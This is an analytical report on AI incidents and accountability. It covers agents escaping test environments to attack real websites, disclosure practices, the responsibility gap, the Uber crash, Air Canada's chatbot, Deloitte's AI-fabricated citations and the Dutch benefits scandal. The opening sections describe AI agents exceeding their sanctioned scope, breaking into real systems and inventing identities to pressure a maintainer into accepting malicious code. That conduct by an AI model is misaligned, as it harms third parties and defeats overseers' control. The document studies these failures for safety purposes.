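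Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from an Irregular test environment (OpenAI, 2026). Eight days after publishing one incident, OpenAI had learned of another it had missed. This is good evidence for publishing failures, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and the results reached OpenAI through Irregular.

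The fourth organisation was the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, so the incident was largely a near miss. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

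| Organisation | Time to detection | Causes in its own practice | What it changed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 days from the July escape, more than 7 weeks from the first warning | Impossible tasks, no monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these tests, warnings that did not reach the right people | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, clearer rules on who can stop or restart a test |
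| Anthropic | About 3 months | Reliance on one layer of defence, no check of the internet connection, no live monitoring of these tests | Software that blocks escape attempts, checks before each run, rules for outside testers |
| Irregular | Learned of the problem through a client | A fictional target with the name of a real website, misunderstandings with clients about the set-up | Written agreement on each set-up, name checks before each run, more manual review |
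| AISI | 3 days | Open internet access, some tasks misconfigured to look impossible, no instructions on how to use the internet | Internet access only when staff can justify it, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

AISI was the fastest, containing the activity within about an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general monitoring of its network, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. Sociologists call it normalisation of deviance when staff get used to a warning or a risk in this way.

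Monitoring these tests is difficult because a security tool that looks for attacks will constantly raise alarms when the model's job is to attack something. The monitor has to distinguish allowed targets from others, so the organisation must first write down which targets are allowed. Incidents are also rare. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* estimates that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the firm's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

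Anthropic attributes the open internet connection both to a misunderstanding with Irregular and to a misconfiguration of the test environment. Better paperwork could help prevent such misunderstandings, and testing the connection before each run could catch a misconfiguration. Both seem worthwhile, but the test would work even if the paperwork were wrong.

Irregular blames "human oversight" for the clash between its fictional company and a real website. But it also recognised that new websites appear all the time, so a name that is safe when an engineer builds a test may not be safe a year later. Rechecking names before each run deals with this, whereas telling engineers to search more carefully when they build the test would not. Irregular also says that clients typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours, but its list of lessons includes no change to those deadlines.

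Anthropic's explanation changed within a month. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two faults in the models. They may have interpreted evidence of the real internet to fit their belief that everything was simulated, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. If Anthropic had stopped investigating in July, it might have fixed only the test environment. Irregular, by contrast, does not think its incident reveals anything notable about any particular model. Because Irregular's clients make those models, outsiders may want an independent assessment.

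OpenAI's most promising change addresses the decision that went wrong on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, someone had to justify stopping. The new rule will sometimes interrupt expensive work unnecessarily, which gives staff a reason to call alerts false too readily. Anthropic has had a similar problem, when reviewers dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms and the tasks stayed in use too long.

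None of the four accounts shows that the failure rate has since fallen. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of failure. Anthropic could test whether its rate has fallen by counting break-ins in new runs. If the six runs were independent and nothing had changed, about 70,000 comparable runs would have only a 5% chance of passing without another break-in. But four of the six runs hit the same organisation. If those four count as one event, Anthropic would need about 141,000 runs without a break-in for equally strong evidence, as many as it originally reviewed.

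### Telling the people affected

When an agent enters an organisation's systems, the organisation needs to start its own corrective-action loop, but it can't do so until somebody notices the intrusion. The earliest break-ins that Anthropic found dated from April, but the company didn't begin contacting the affected organisations until 27 July. Even a minor breach is harder to investigate after three months, because old logs may be gone and others may have used the same weakness since.

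Almost all of that delay came from slow detection, since Anthropic made contact three days after identifying the incidents. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay, but it doesn't speed up notification. For that, a company needs a rule on who contacts the affected organisation and by when.

OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. The company at first decided not to publish the incident, saying it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Similarity is a poor reason to leave out a failure, because if the same failure keeps happening, its cause may be common or an earlier repair may not have worked.

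OpenAI has since become more open. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in mid-September the company disclosed six incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 incidents, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

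All this was voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that wider legal duties would be more durable. Existing duties may not cover such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the incident does not fit cleanly into any of the reporting categories in the EU's code of practice.

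### What incident collections can show

It is tempting to treat the 19 cases as a measure of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. But the number of published cases depends on four things:

published cases = exposure × failure rate × share detected × share published

If a company halves its failure rate but triples the share of failures it detects, it will publish 50% more cases. OpenAI's agents may have failed more often in May and June, or its investigators may have examined those months most closely.

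METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 24 incidents from public sources in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only incidents with enough public detail, so a company that published nothing would have no incidents on the list. The counts therefore do not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's.

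Duplicates distort the numbers further. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a public incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Two of its entries, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and, ten days later, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), cover the same Hugging Face break-in. Conversely, a single entry could cover thousands of edits to a wiki.

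Even when the number of runs is known, rates from different organisations may not be comparable. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, nearly 2,000 times the share of runs in which Anthropic found break-ins. But AISI had deliberately left internet access open, and it counted any action outside the scope of the test, while Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems. AISI's agents also found and reused material that earlier agents had left online, so its runs were not independent.

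Collections are much better evidence about causes than about rates, because a single case proves that a failure can happen. After reading about Irregular's name clash, the retailer might check whether the made-up customers in its own tests have email addresses that belong to real people. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes without calculating rates. They would like registries to publish exposure too. Until then, even the mix of causes in a collection may be misleading, because an agent that sends strange network traffic sets off alarms, while one that wrongly refuses a refund usually does not.

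### The case for independent investigators

OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI all investigated failures in their own tests. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) argues that AI needs investigators like those who examine air crashes. The first independent air crash investigation took place in 1912, and Britain set up a permanent body in 1915. Air crash investigators examine the whole system, from the technology to its regulators, and do not assign blame or liability. They involve everyone with a stake in the accident but keep control of the findings.

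The nearest equivalent in 2026 was an investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research, who examined how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. Anthropic and AISI also planned reviews by METR. An investigator who sees several cases can notice shared causes, such as the impossible tasks at both OpenAI and AISI. But METR works by invitation, and the organisation under review can influence what METR sees.

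AI failures would be harder to investigate than air crashes in some ways. They are much more common, and the evidence is mostly on company servers, often in private conversations, rather than in physical wreckage. An investigating body could not take every case, so it would need a threshold based on severity or novelty. It would also need a legal right to have logs preserved. Companies would have to spend time on this and give up some secrecy, but the burden would probably be small compared with the harm from several of them making the same mistake.

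Independence also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the findings. Macrae reports that after a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla did not even acknowledge the recommendations of US federal investigators. After Herzberg's death, Uber committed to building a safety management system for its test cars, but allowed itself up to five years to do so.

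## Assigning responsibility

A finding leads to change only when someone has the job of acting on it. But when people ask who is responsible for an AI system's failure, they may mean who had the task, who has to answer for the result, who is to blame, or who is liable.

Nobody updated the returns period in the agent, largely because the task belonged to no one. The head of customer service may still have to answer for the mistake, by explaining to customers what went wrong and what will change, despite having had no part in it. Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted badly and could have acted better. It might fall on a manager who knew that the agent kept its own copy of the rules and told nobody. Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty, and the retailer probably owes those customers their refunds whether or not anyone is to blame.

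Before anything fails, an organisation can assign tasks and decide who will answer for them. It has much less control over blame and liability, which colleagues, newspapers and courts settle afterwards.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands, an idea from political theory, to software. When dozens of people each build a small part of a system, often no one person both caused the harm and could have foreseen it, so nobody seems to be to blame even though the group has plainly done something wrong. Nissenbaum thought that other habits, such as treating bugs as a fact of nature, made this worse. *What's my role?* (2024), which models who is responsible for what in safety-critical AI, cites a similar worry that the inevitability of bugs in machine learning can become an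 excuse. The fact that some errors are inevitable doesn't excuse a particular error that a simple check would have caught.

*No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the obstacles to accountability for AI into nine categories and presents each as a condition under which accountability cannot be achieved. One is many hands within a single organisation, where several teams or levels of management share a responsibility and nobody has to answer for it. "Cannot" seems too strong here, because a company can name one person to answer for many people's work, as newspapers do with their editors.

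Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which could arise even if a single person had built the machine. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that a machine that learns as it goes may do things that neither of them could have predicted or prevented. It would then be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine, so there would be nobody to hold responsible.

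The best reply is that people choose to use an unpredictable machine. The retailer can predict that a language model will sometimes invent a rule, even if it cannot predict that its agent will tell a particular customer that sale items are exempt from refunds. It can also check refusals against the written policy. If it skips the check, it is to blame for taking the risk, just as a dog owner who leaves the gate open is to blame for a bite without knowing whom the dog would bite. Deborah Johnson (2015) argued similarly that a responsibility gap depends on human choices about how to assign responsibility, and that the technology does not make one inevitable.

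This reply doesn't cover every case. If the retailer takes every reasonable precaution and the agent still fails in some new way, perhaps nobody is to blame. That also happens in accidents without computers, and the retailer can still explain the failure, repair it and pay for it. John Danaher (2016) warned that even a gap in blame alone could be dangerous, because people who have suffered harm want to see someone punished and may settle on a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment.

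When a machine fails, the person working most closely with it is the most likely scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having little control over what happened. Dobbe connects this to laws that require human oversight of AI. The overseer may approve the system's outputs without real scrutiny, and then take the blame for failures that began elsewhere.

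### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is often given as an example of a moral crumple zone, and it fits only in part. The last seconds, as set out in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US transport accident investigators, and by Macrae, went like this:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
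|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down |
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would probably have seen her |
| About 2 | Last moment for a driver to brake fully and stop in time, by the investigators' calculation |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and began its one-second wait |
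| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The wait ended and an alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, and it never detected that she was crossing the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The alarm came almost two seconds too late for anyone to respond. But the NTSB estimated that an operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to act. The safety of the test therefore depended on Vasquez watching an empty road for hours without any help from the software.

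The investigators named her failure to do so as the probable cause. They listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. They also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB found that the Uber division running the tests had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers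 therefore knew that operators looked at their phones, but they treated it as individual misconduct. The NTSB considered it a predictable effect of the job, because people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse at it as the failures become rarer.

Macrae groups the causes under five headings: the system's structure, its organisation, its technology, what people knew about it, and the company's culture. The most useful part of the analysis covers how these causes contributed to one another. Uber's leaders wanted more miles driven, and press reports linked that goal to the decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. They also wanted smoother rides, which the reports linked to the limits on emergency braking. Many of these reports relied on unnamed company sources, so the motives are less certain than the NTSB's findings. Macrae calls the framework provisional because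 it rests on one case.

Vasquez faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). In March 2019 a county prosecutor wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB had concluded that she was looking towards her personal phone. Her lawyers also argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car.

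Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the legal outcome better than the crash itself. Vasquez had more control than the term implies, because she could have looked at the road. But she was the only person who faced criminal charges, although managers had chosen to use a single operator, leave the cameras unwatched and have the alarm sound late. The NTSB's chair, quoted in Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions". Vasquez and the company can both be responsible for it.

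The NTSB does not assign fault when it names a "probable cause", and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Its investigators look for what to change, and Uber could change far more than Vasquez could. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, installed live monitoring of operators' attention, and kept the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes switched on. In Uber's own simulation, later software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

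### What an owner needs

Organisations often try to solve the problem of many hands by naming an owner for each risk. This helps little unless the owner has the information to notice a problem and the authority and time to act on it. Dobbe sets similar conditions for any controller, but doesn't include time. Vasquez had the authority to brake, but the software didn't alert her when it couldn't reliably interpret what it detected, and its only warning left her a fifth of a second to react.

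Time is the easiest of these to overlook, because a shortage may appear only when the system is busy. Suppose 5% of refund requests are for more than £200 and each of these takes 12 minutes to check properly. In an ordinary month the retailer gets 1,000 such claims, which take 200 hours to check, so two people with 120 hours each can manage. In January it gets 35,000 requests, including 1,750 large claims, and the same two people have about eight minutes for each. They can let the queue grow or check less carefully. If they approve a fraudulent £900 claim, the log will record which of them approved it, but not that they had too little time to check every claim properly. The manager who sets staffing levels should be responsible for that risk.

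Owners also need an escalation route for problems they can't solve, which sets out whom to tell, how quickly that person must reply, and what happens if no reply comes. Organisations tend to leave out the last part. At the retailer, an engineer who suspects a serious fault might call the duty manager, and if nobody answers within an hour, the payment limit could drop to £50 automatically. At Uber, staff could not stop the tests themselves, and the person in charge of safety was also in charge of operations, so reporting a danger meant asking that person to slow operations down. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about many hands in government, proposed giving conflicting responsibilities to different bodies, according to *What's my role?*.

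Responsibilities also have to be met after people, tools or checks change. When Uber removed the second operator, it moved that person's listed duty, noting unusual events, to a tablet that the remaining operator used. But the second operator had also watched the road, and, as the NTSB points out, their presence had reminded the driver to do the job properly. The tablet could do neither. Before removing a person, a tool or a check, a team should ask what it does beyond its listed duties.

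Staff turnover causes the same sort of loss more slowly. If the only policy manager who knows that the agent has its own copy of the rules leaves in June, the next rule change, in July, will go wrong. It is safer to assign each responsibility to a post, list the current holder's name beside it, and make the handover part of leaving the job. The retailer can easily test the list by sending every named owner a practice alert twice a year and seeing who replies, since at least one will probably have left.

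### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often organise these duties into three lines of defence. The teams that run the business own its risks and manage them day to day. A separate risk function challenges those teams' decisions and sets limits. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether the other two are doing their jobs. Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed that AI companies adopt this structure, partly to expose risks that nobody covers. For the refund agent, the refund team would be the first line, a risk manager who can refuse a release would be the second, and an auditor who samples the logs once a year would be the third.

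Uber's test division had almost nothing beyond the first line. But an organisation can have all three lines and still manage risk badly. After the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It had blurred responsibilities, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money. Similarly, a refund manager can treat the risk manager's signature as proof that the agent is safe, while the risk manager assumes that the refund team has done the testing.

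Extra lines, like two agents that share a model, add little protection if they all miss the same things. If the risk manager and the auditor both work from the refund team's own report, neither will find what the team left out. Each line therefore needs some evidence of its own, such as refund decisions that the auditor picks from the payment records. A small retailer can't afford three departments, but it can ask someone in finance who doesn't answer to the refund manager to check fifty decisions a month.

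### Somebody else's job

All this assumes a single organisation, but few AI systems come from one. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, many of whom thought that the questions in ethics guidelines were not theirs to answer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes from the study that when a system consists of separate modules, people take responsibility for the module they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. In an older interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers wanted to prevent harm but still left the main responsibility with their users. One developer of healthcare software was a partial exception and felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. Interviews like these can't show how common the attitude is, but they make it easy to understand, since most engineers never meet the people their work affects.

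The attitude is not always evasion, because someone who builds a general tool often cannot know how a customer will use it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the customer may not know the risks either. Suppliers may keep information to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when someone combines several companies' products. Poor records then make it hard to trace a failure to its source. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

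When a customer sues, a court or tribunal can decide who is responsible. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot suggested that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada did not allow that, and refused the refund. According to Business Law Today, the airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site and that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. Many accounts say that it claimed the chatbot was a separate legal entity. However, the passage that the law firm Lerners quotes begins "In effect", so this may be the tribunal's description of the argument and not the airline's own words.

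The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one page against another. According to Mondaq, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that he lost money by relying on it. None of these requirements depends on who built the chatbot, so the airline could not avoid liability by blaming a supplier or the software itself.

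*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reported that Moffatt won $650.88 in damages. The total award was $812.02. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum is tiny. If one misled customer in a hundred brought such a claim, the average cost to an airline would be about $8 per misled customer, which may be less than the cost of fixing the chatbot. Liability determines who pays, but awards this small give a company little reason to prevent similar cases.

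The failure at Deloitte Australia involved more parties. In December 2024 the country's employment department hired the consultancy to review the computer system behind its welfare penalties. Willison (2025), in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*, gives the price as A$440,000. The report, dated July 2025, cited works that did not exist, including two books attributed to a real legal scholar. Deloitte's reviewers and the department both missed the errors. A welfare academic found them, and a journalist raised them with the department in August.

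Letters that the department, DEWR (2025), later released show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use particular AI tools to analyse computer code, but Deloitte staff had also used AI to complete citations and summarise a court case. The firm accepted that this had probably caused the errors. It told the finance department that DEWR knew the cause. DEWR replied that nobody had told it that AI was involved, and asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, about 22% of the price. Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

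In an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following its own review processes, and its chief executive did not blame the software or a junior employee. That is a proper way to answer for a failure, though it also shows that the firm had a safeguard that did not work in practice. Deloitte's explanation was less complete. In its letter about the corrected report, the firm mentioned the agreed use of AI on code, but not the use on citations that had probably caused the problem. It also said that the findings and recommendations stand, which a reader would have to check independently.

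### The refund agent's assignments

Suppose that, besides renting its model, the retailer buys the software that connects it to orders and payments from a vendor. A first attempt at assigning the work might look like this:

| Task | Owner | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's returns rules current | Retailer's policy team | The team doesn't know that the agent has its own copy |
| Make the model less likely to invent rules | Model provider | The provider never hears about the retailer's cases |
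| Check refusals against the policy before sending them | Nobody | Retailer and vendor each think the other does it |
| Prevent duplicate payments | Software vendor | Duplicates show up only in the retailer's accounts |
| Keep the agent out of other customers' files | Vendor builds the guard, retailer tests it | Nobody has to repeat the test after the vendor's updates |
| Give warning of a new model version | Model provider | The notice goes to the retailer's purchasing department and stops there |
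| Decide claims above £200 | Retailer's support staff | Too little time in January |
| Stop the agent at night | Retailer's duty manager | The off switch is in the vendor's software, and the manager has no login |
| Find and repay customers whom the agent wrongly refused | Nobody | The plan ends when the agent is working again |

Most tasks have an owner, but the owner often lacks something that another team or company holds. For example, the retailer's accounts staff need to send the vendor a list of the duplicate payments each week. Naming more owners would not help with these payments.

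*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while leaving the main responsibility with the regulated user. When a retailer's AI system invents a refund rule, different parties meet different criteria. The provider controls the model and contributed its tendency to invent rules, the retailer knows the actual policy, and the vendor is best placed to add an automatic check. This is a reason to give each party a separate task and to make the retailer answer to the customer for all three.

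Statutes give providers and deployers some duties, but contracts would have to assign most of the tasks in this table. The retailer could ask for 30 days' notice of a new model, sent to a named engineer, and for a telephone number that somebody at the vendor answers at night. It may not get all of this, because a large model provider has little reason to negotiate with one shop and may offer everyone the same terms. If a supplier refuses a task, the retailer has to take it on, for example by running its own test cases every morning, or give the agent less to do.

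Before launch, the retailer could invite someone from each company to spend an hour working through an imaginary failure, such as the agent refusing every request for shoes at nine o'clock on a Saturday night. Each person says what they would see, whom they would call and what they could switch off. If everyone is waiting for somebody else to act, the retailer has found a gap in responsibility without any customer losing money.

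## Ethical review

In an exercise like that, everyone could do their job well and the agent could still treat customers unfairly. Suppose the retailer tells it to refuse every request in which the customer has mistyped the order number. The agent could follow this rule perfectly for years, and its reliability case would record no failures, because the retailer decided what counts as a failure and the customers had no say. In an ethical review, somebody asks whether the system should be doing this at all, which of its errors matter most and who suffers them.

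### Who bears the errors

The retailer's target allows the agent to get 0.5% of decisions wrong, or 100 a month. Suppose the tenth of customers who are least fluent in English make a tenth of the requests, and the agent gets 2% of their decisions wrong. They would then get 40 of the 100 errors. The error rate for everyone else would be 0.33%, so a less fluent customer would be six times as likely to get a wrong decision.

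Lowering the overall error rate can widen this gap. If engineers halve the errors for fluent customers and change nothing else, the overall rate falls to 0.35%, well within the error budget. Less fluent customers then suffer 40 of the 70 remaining errors and are twelve times as likely as fluent customers to get a wrong decision.

The weekly sample of 400 decisions would not reveal the problem, because it contains on average less than one error from this group. If the retailer reviewed another 200 of the group's decisions each week and raised an alarm at three errors, it would have about a 76% chance of noticing the 2% rate in any one week. If the group's rate were the same as everyone else's, the retailer would raise a false alarm about once every 33 weeks.

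The error total also doesn't show who loses money. An agent that demands more proof will make fewer wrong payments, which cost the retailer, but more wrong refusals, which cost the customer. If the two changes are the same size, an error budget that counts both kinds of error equally will show no change. But £60 means little to the retailer and may be a week's food for the customer, so a reviewer might want to count each wrong refusal as two or three errors, though no test result can determine the right number.

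### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dobbe treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as the failure of a risk model without safeguards. Official inquiries describe a broader failure, in which the model helped choose whom to check and harsh rules caused much of the harm.

Dutch parents can claim part of their childcare costs from the tax administration's benefits office. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a 2020 report by a committee of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer), describes an "all-or-nothing" rule. If a signature was missing or a parent had not paid their full share of the costs, the office demanded the entire year's benefit back. The poorest parents received the largest benefits, so they generally faced the largest demands.

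The law did not explicitly require this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the office to assess each case individually and saw room for proportionate reductions, though he thought the strict approach could also be argued. The office chose the strict approach, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019. When parliament wrote the underlying law, the cabinet had also rejected a hardship clause, arguing that the office had to work like a machine and that exceptions would put sand in the gears.

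When the office suspected fraud around a childcare provider, it could also subject all the provider's customers to extremely strict checks and stop their benefits. Officials assumed, without figures to support this, that about 80% of such parents were in the wrong and 20% were honest. Even if they were right, a group of 300 families would include 60 honest ones. In 2015 senior officials noted that they should raise this "dilemma" with politicians. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no record of what had happened to it.

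If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, the parent could not get a repayment plan based on income. Someone who owed €24,000 had to pay €1,000 a month for two years, and the office could seize a car or force the sale of a home. Between 2012 and 2019, the office applied this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. The government later examined a sample and judged 94% of the labels unjustified by current standards. Some were judged unjustified because officials had not properly recorded or explained their reasons, so the figure doesn't mean that 94% of these parents had done nothing wrong.

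The office might have looked reliable by some of the measures engineers use, because it treated parents similarly and judges kept approving its decisions.

The committee's remit excluded the risk model, which the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated separately. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It found that the office had used a self-learning model since 2013 to select applications for staff to check. From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's dozens of indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it were more likely to be checked, which the authority found discriminatory. The office had added the indicator based on the results of its earlier checks. If those checks had concentrated on foreigners, the model could have inherited the bias.

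Removing nationality would not have been enough. According to a document from the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house, an indicator based on age and citizen number also had a discriminatory effect. The people it helped to select were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The national human rights institute looked at the office's methods as a whole and concluded, as the Dutch government acknowledged in its reply, that they had affected people of foreign origin "considerably more often".

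At least one person inside the tax administration raised the alarm. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a specialist at the benefits office, sent its managers a memo that set out the office's mistakes and argued for compensation. Nobody informed the state secretary, the junior minister in charge. That September he told parliament that there was no sign of unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic. DutchNews.nl's *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024) reports that in December 2024 Palmen took charge of compensating the parents.

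The tax administration also had an internal privacy supervisor. The administration kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, much of it wrong or out of date, and waited more than a year to ask the supervisor for advice on the risks. That delay accounted for €450,000 of a €3.7 million fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022).

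A second parliamentary inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and the law"), blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts for what had happened. It also found that the government counted on recovered benefits to pay for fraud work, which gave officials a financial motive to look for fraud where none existed. Authorities took some of the affected children into care, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025) concedes that they did so without sufficiently recognising what had caused the families' problems.

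### How a review works

A review needs a trigger that does not depend on the project team's opinion of its own work. The retailer might require a review whenever the agent gets a new power, serves a new group of customers or begins to apply a stricter rule, or when the number of contested refusals passes a set limit. The Dutch office's move from individual checks to group checks would have counted as a stricter rule and triggered a review.

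Reviewers need to see more than the team's summary. If they saw only the refund agent's 0.5% average error rate, they would have nothing to object to. They should also have the agent's actual instructions, its errors broken down by type of customer, and a random sample of the refusals that customers contested.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) divides ethical review into four tasks. Reviewers identify worries about a system, link each worry to a general requirement, choose measures, and look for conflicts between the measures. The seven requirements come from an assessment list that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. They are human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

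The result should be a short list of conditions that engineers can test. At the retailer it might include these:

| Worry | Condition | Test before launch | Alarm in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less fluent customers get more wrong decisions | Their error rate stays below 1% | No more than 4 errors in 1,000 of their past requests | 3 errors in a weekly sample of 200 |
| Customers can't challenge a refusal | A person who did not make the decision answers within five days | Staff pose as customers and complain | Any complaint older than five days |
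| The agent treats mistakes as fraud | It may pass a suspicion to staff but not refuse because of it | 300 honest requests with odd details, and no refusals for fraud | Staff reject more than half of its suspicions in a month |

To compare error rates as the first row requires, the retailer has to know which customers are less fluent, and it has no record of this. Software could guess from their messages, but then the retailer would hold a label that someone might later use to treat these customers with more suspicion. The Dutch office kept data on dual nationality for years without needing it. One compromise is to let reviewers judge fluency when they read a sampled request, keep only the totals and delete the individual labels. This is slower, because reviewers have to read many requests to find 200 from less fluent customers.

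Finally, somebody has to decide what happens if a condition fails. The project team has a reason to answer the reviewers quickly if the release can't go ahead until they agree, as at a release gate. Reviewers who can only advise may get no answer until after the launch.

### Three designs

The best-known design for ethical review inside a company is in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom then worked at Google. Before a system launches, employees from outside the product team audit it in five stages. They define the scope and possible social impact, map the people involved, collect documents on the data and model, test the system, and write a report with a plan for repairs. The tests include failure mode and effects analysis. Their example is an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, so the paper contains no evidence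 about whether such audits reduce harm.

The audit compares a product with the company's own principles, which the company can change. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. An auditor might therefore have objected to a product in January and passed it in March on the same evidence. Two of the paper's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's ethics research team. Both were gone by early 2021, Gebru after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her.

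Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers research rather than products. Researchers who apply to certain grant programmes must describe the risks their project poses to society and say how they will reduce them. A panel of professors from several fields discusses this with them, and the university withholds the grant until they complete the review. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year. In their survey, 58% of researchers felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, though with so few respondents the true share could be from 37% to 77%. All respondents were willing to go through it again. Stanford has since extended the review to other programmes.

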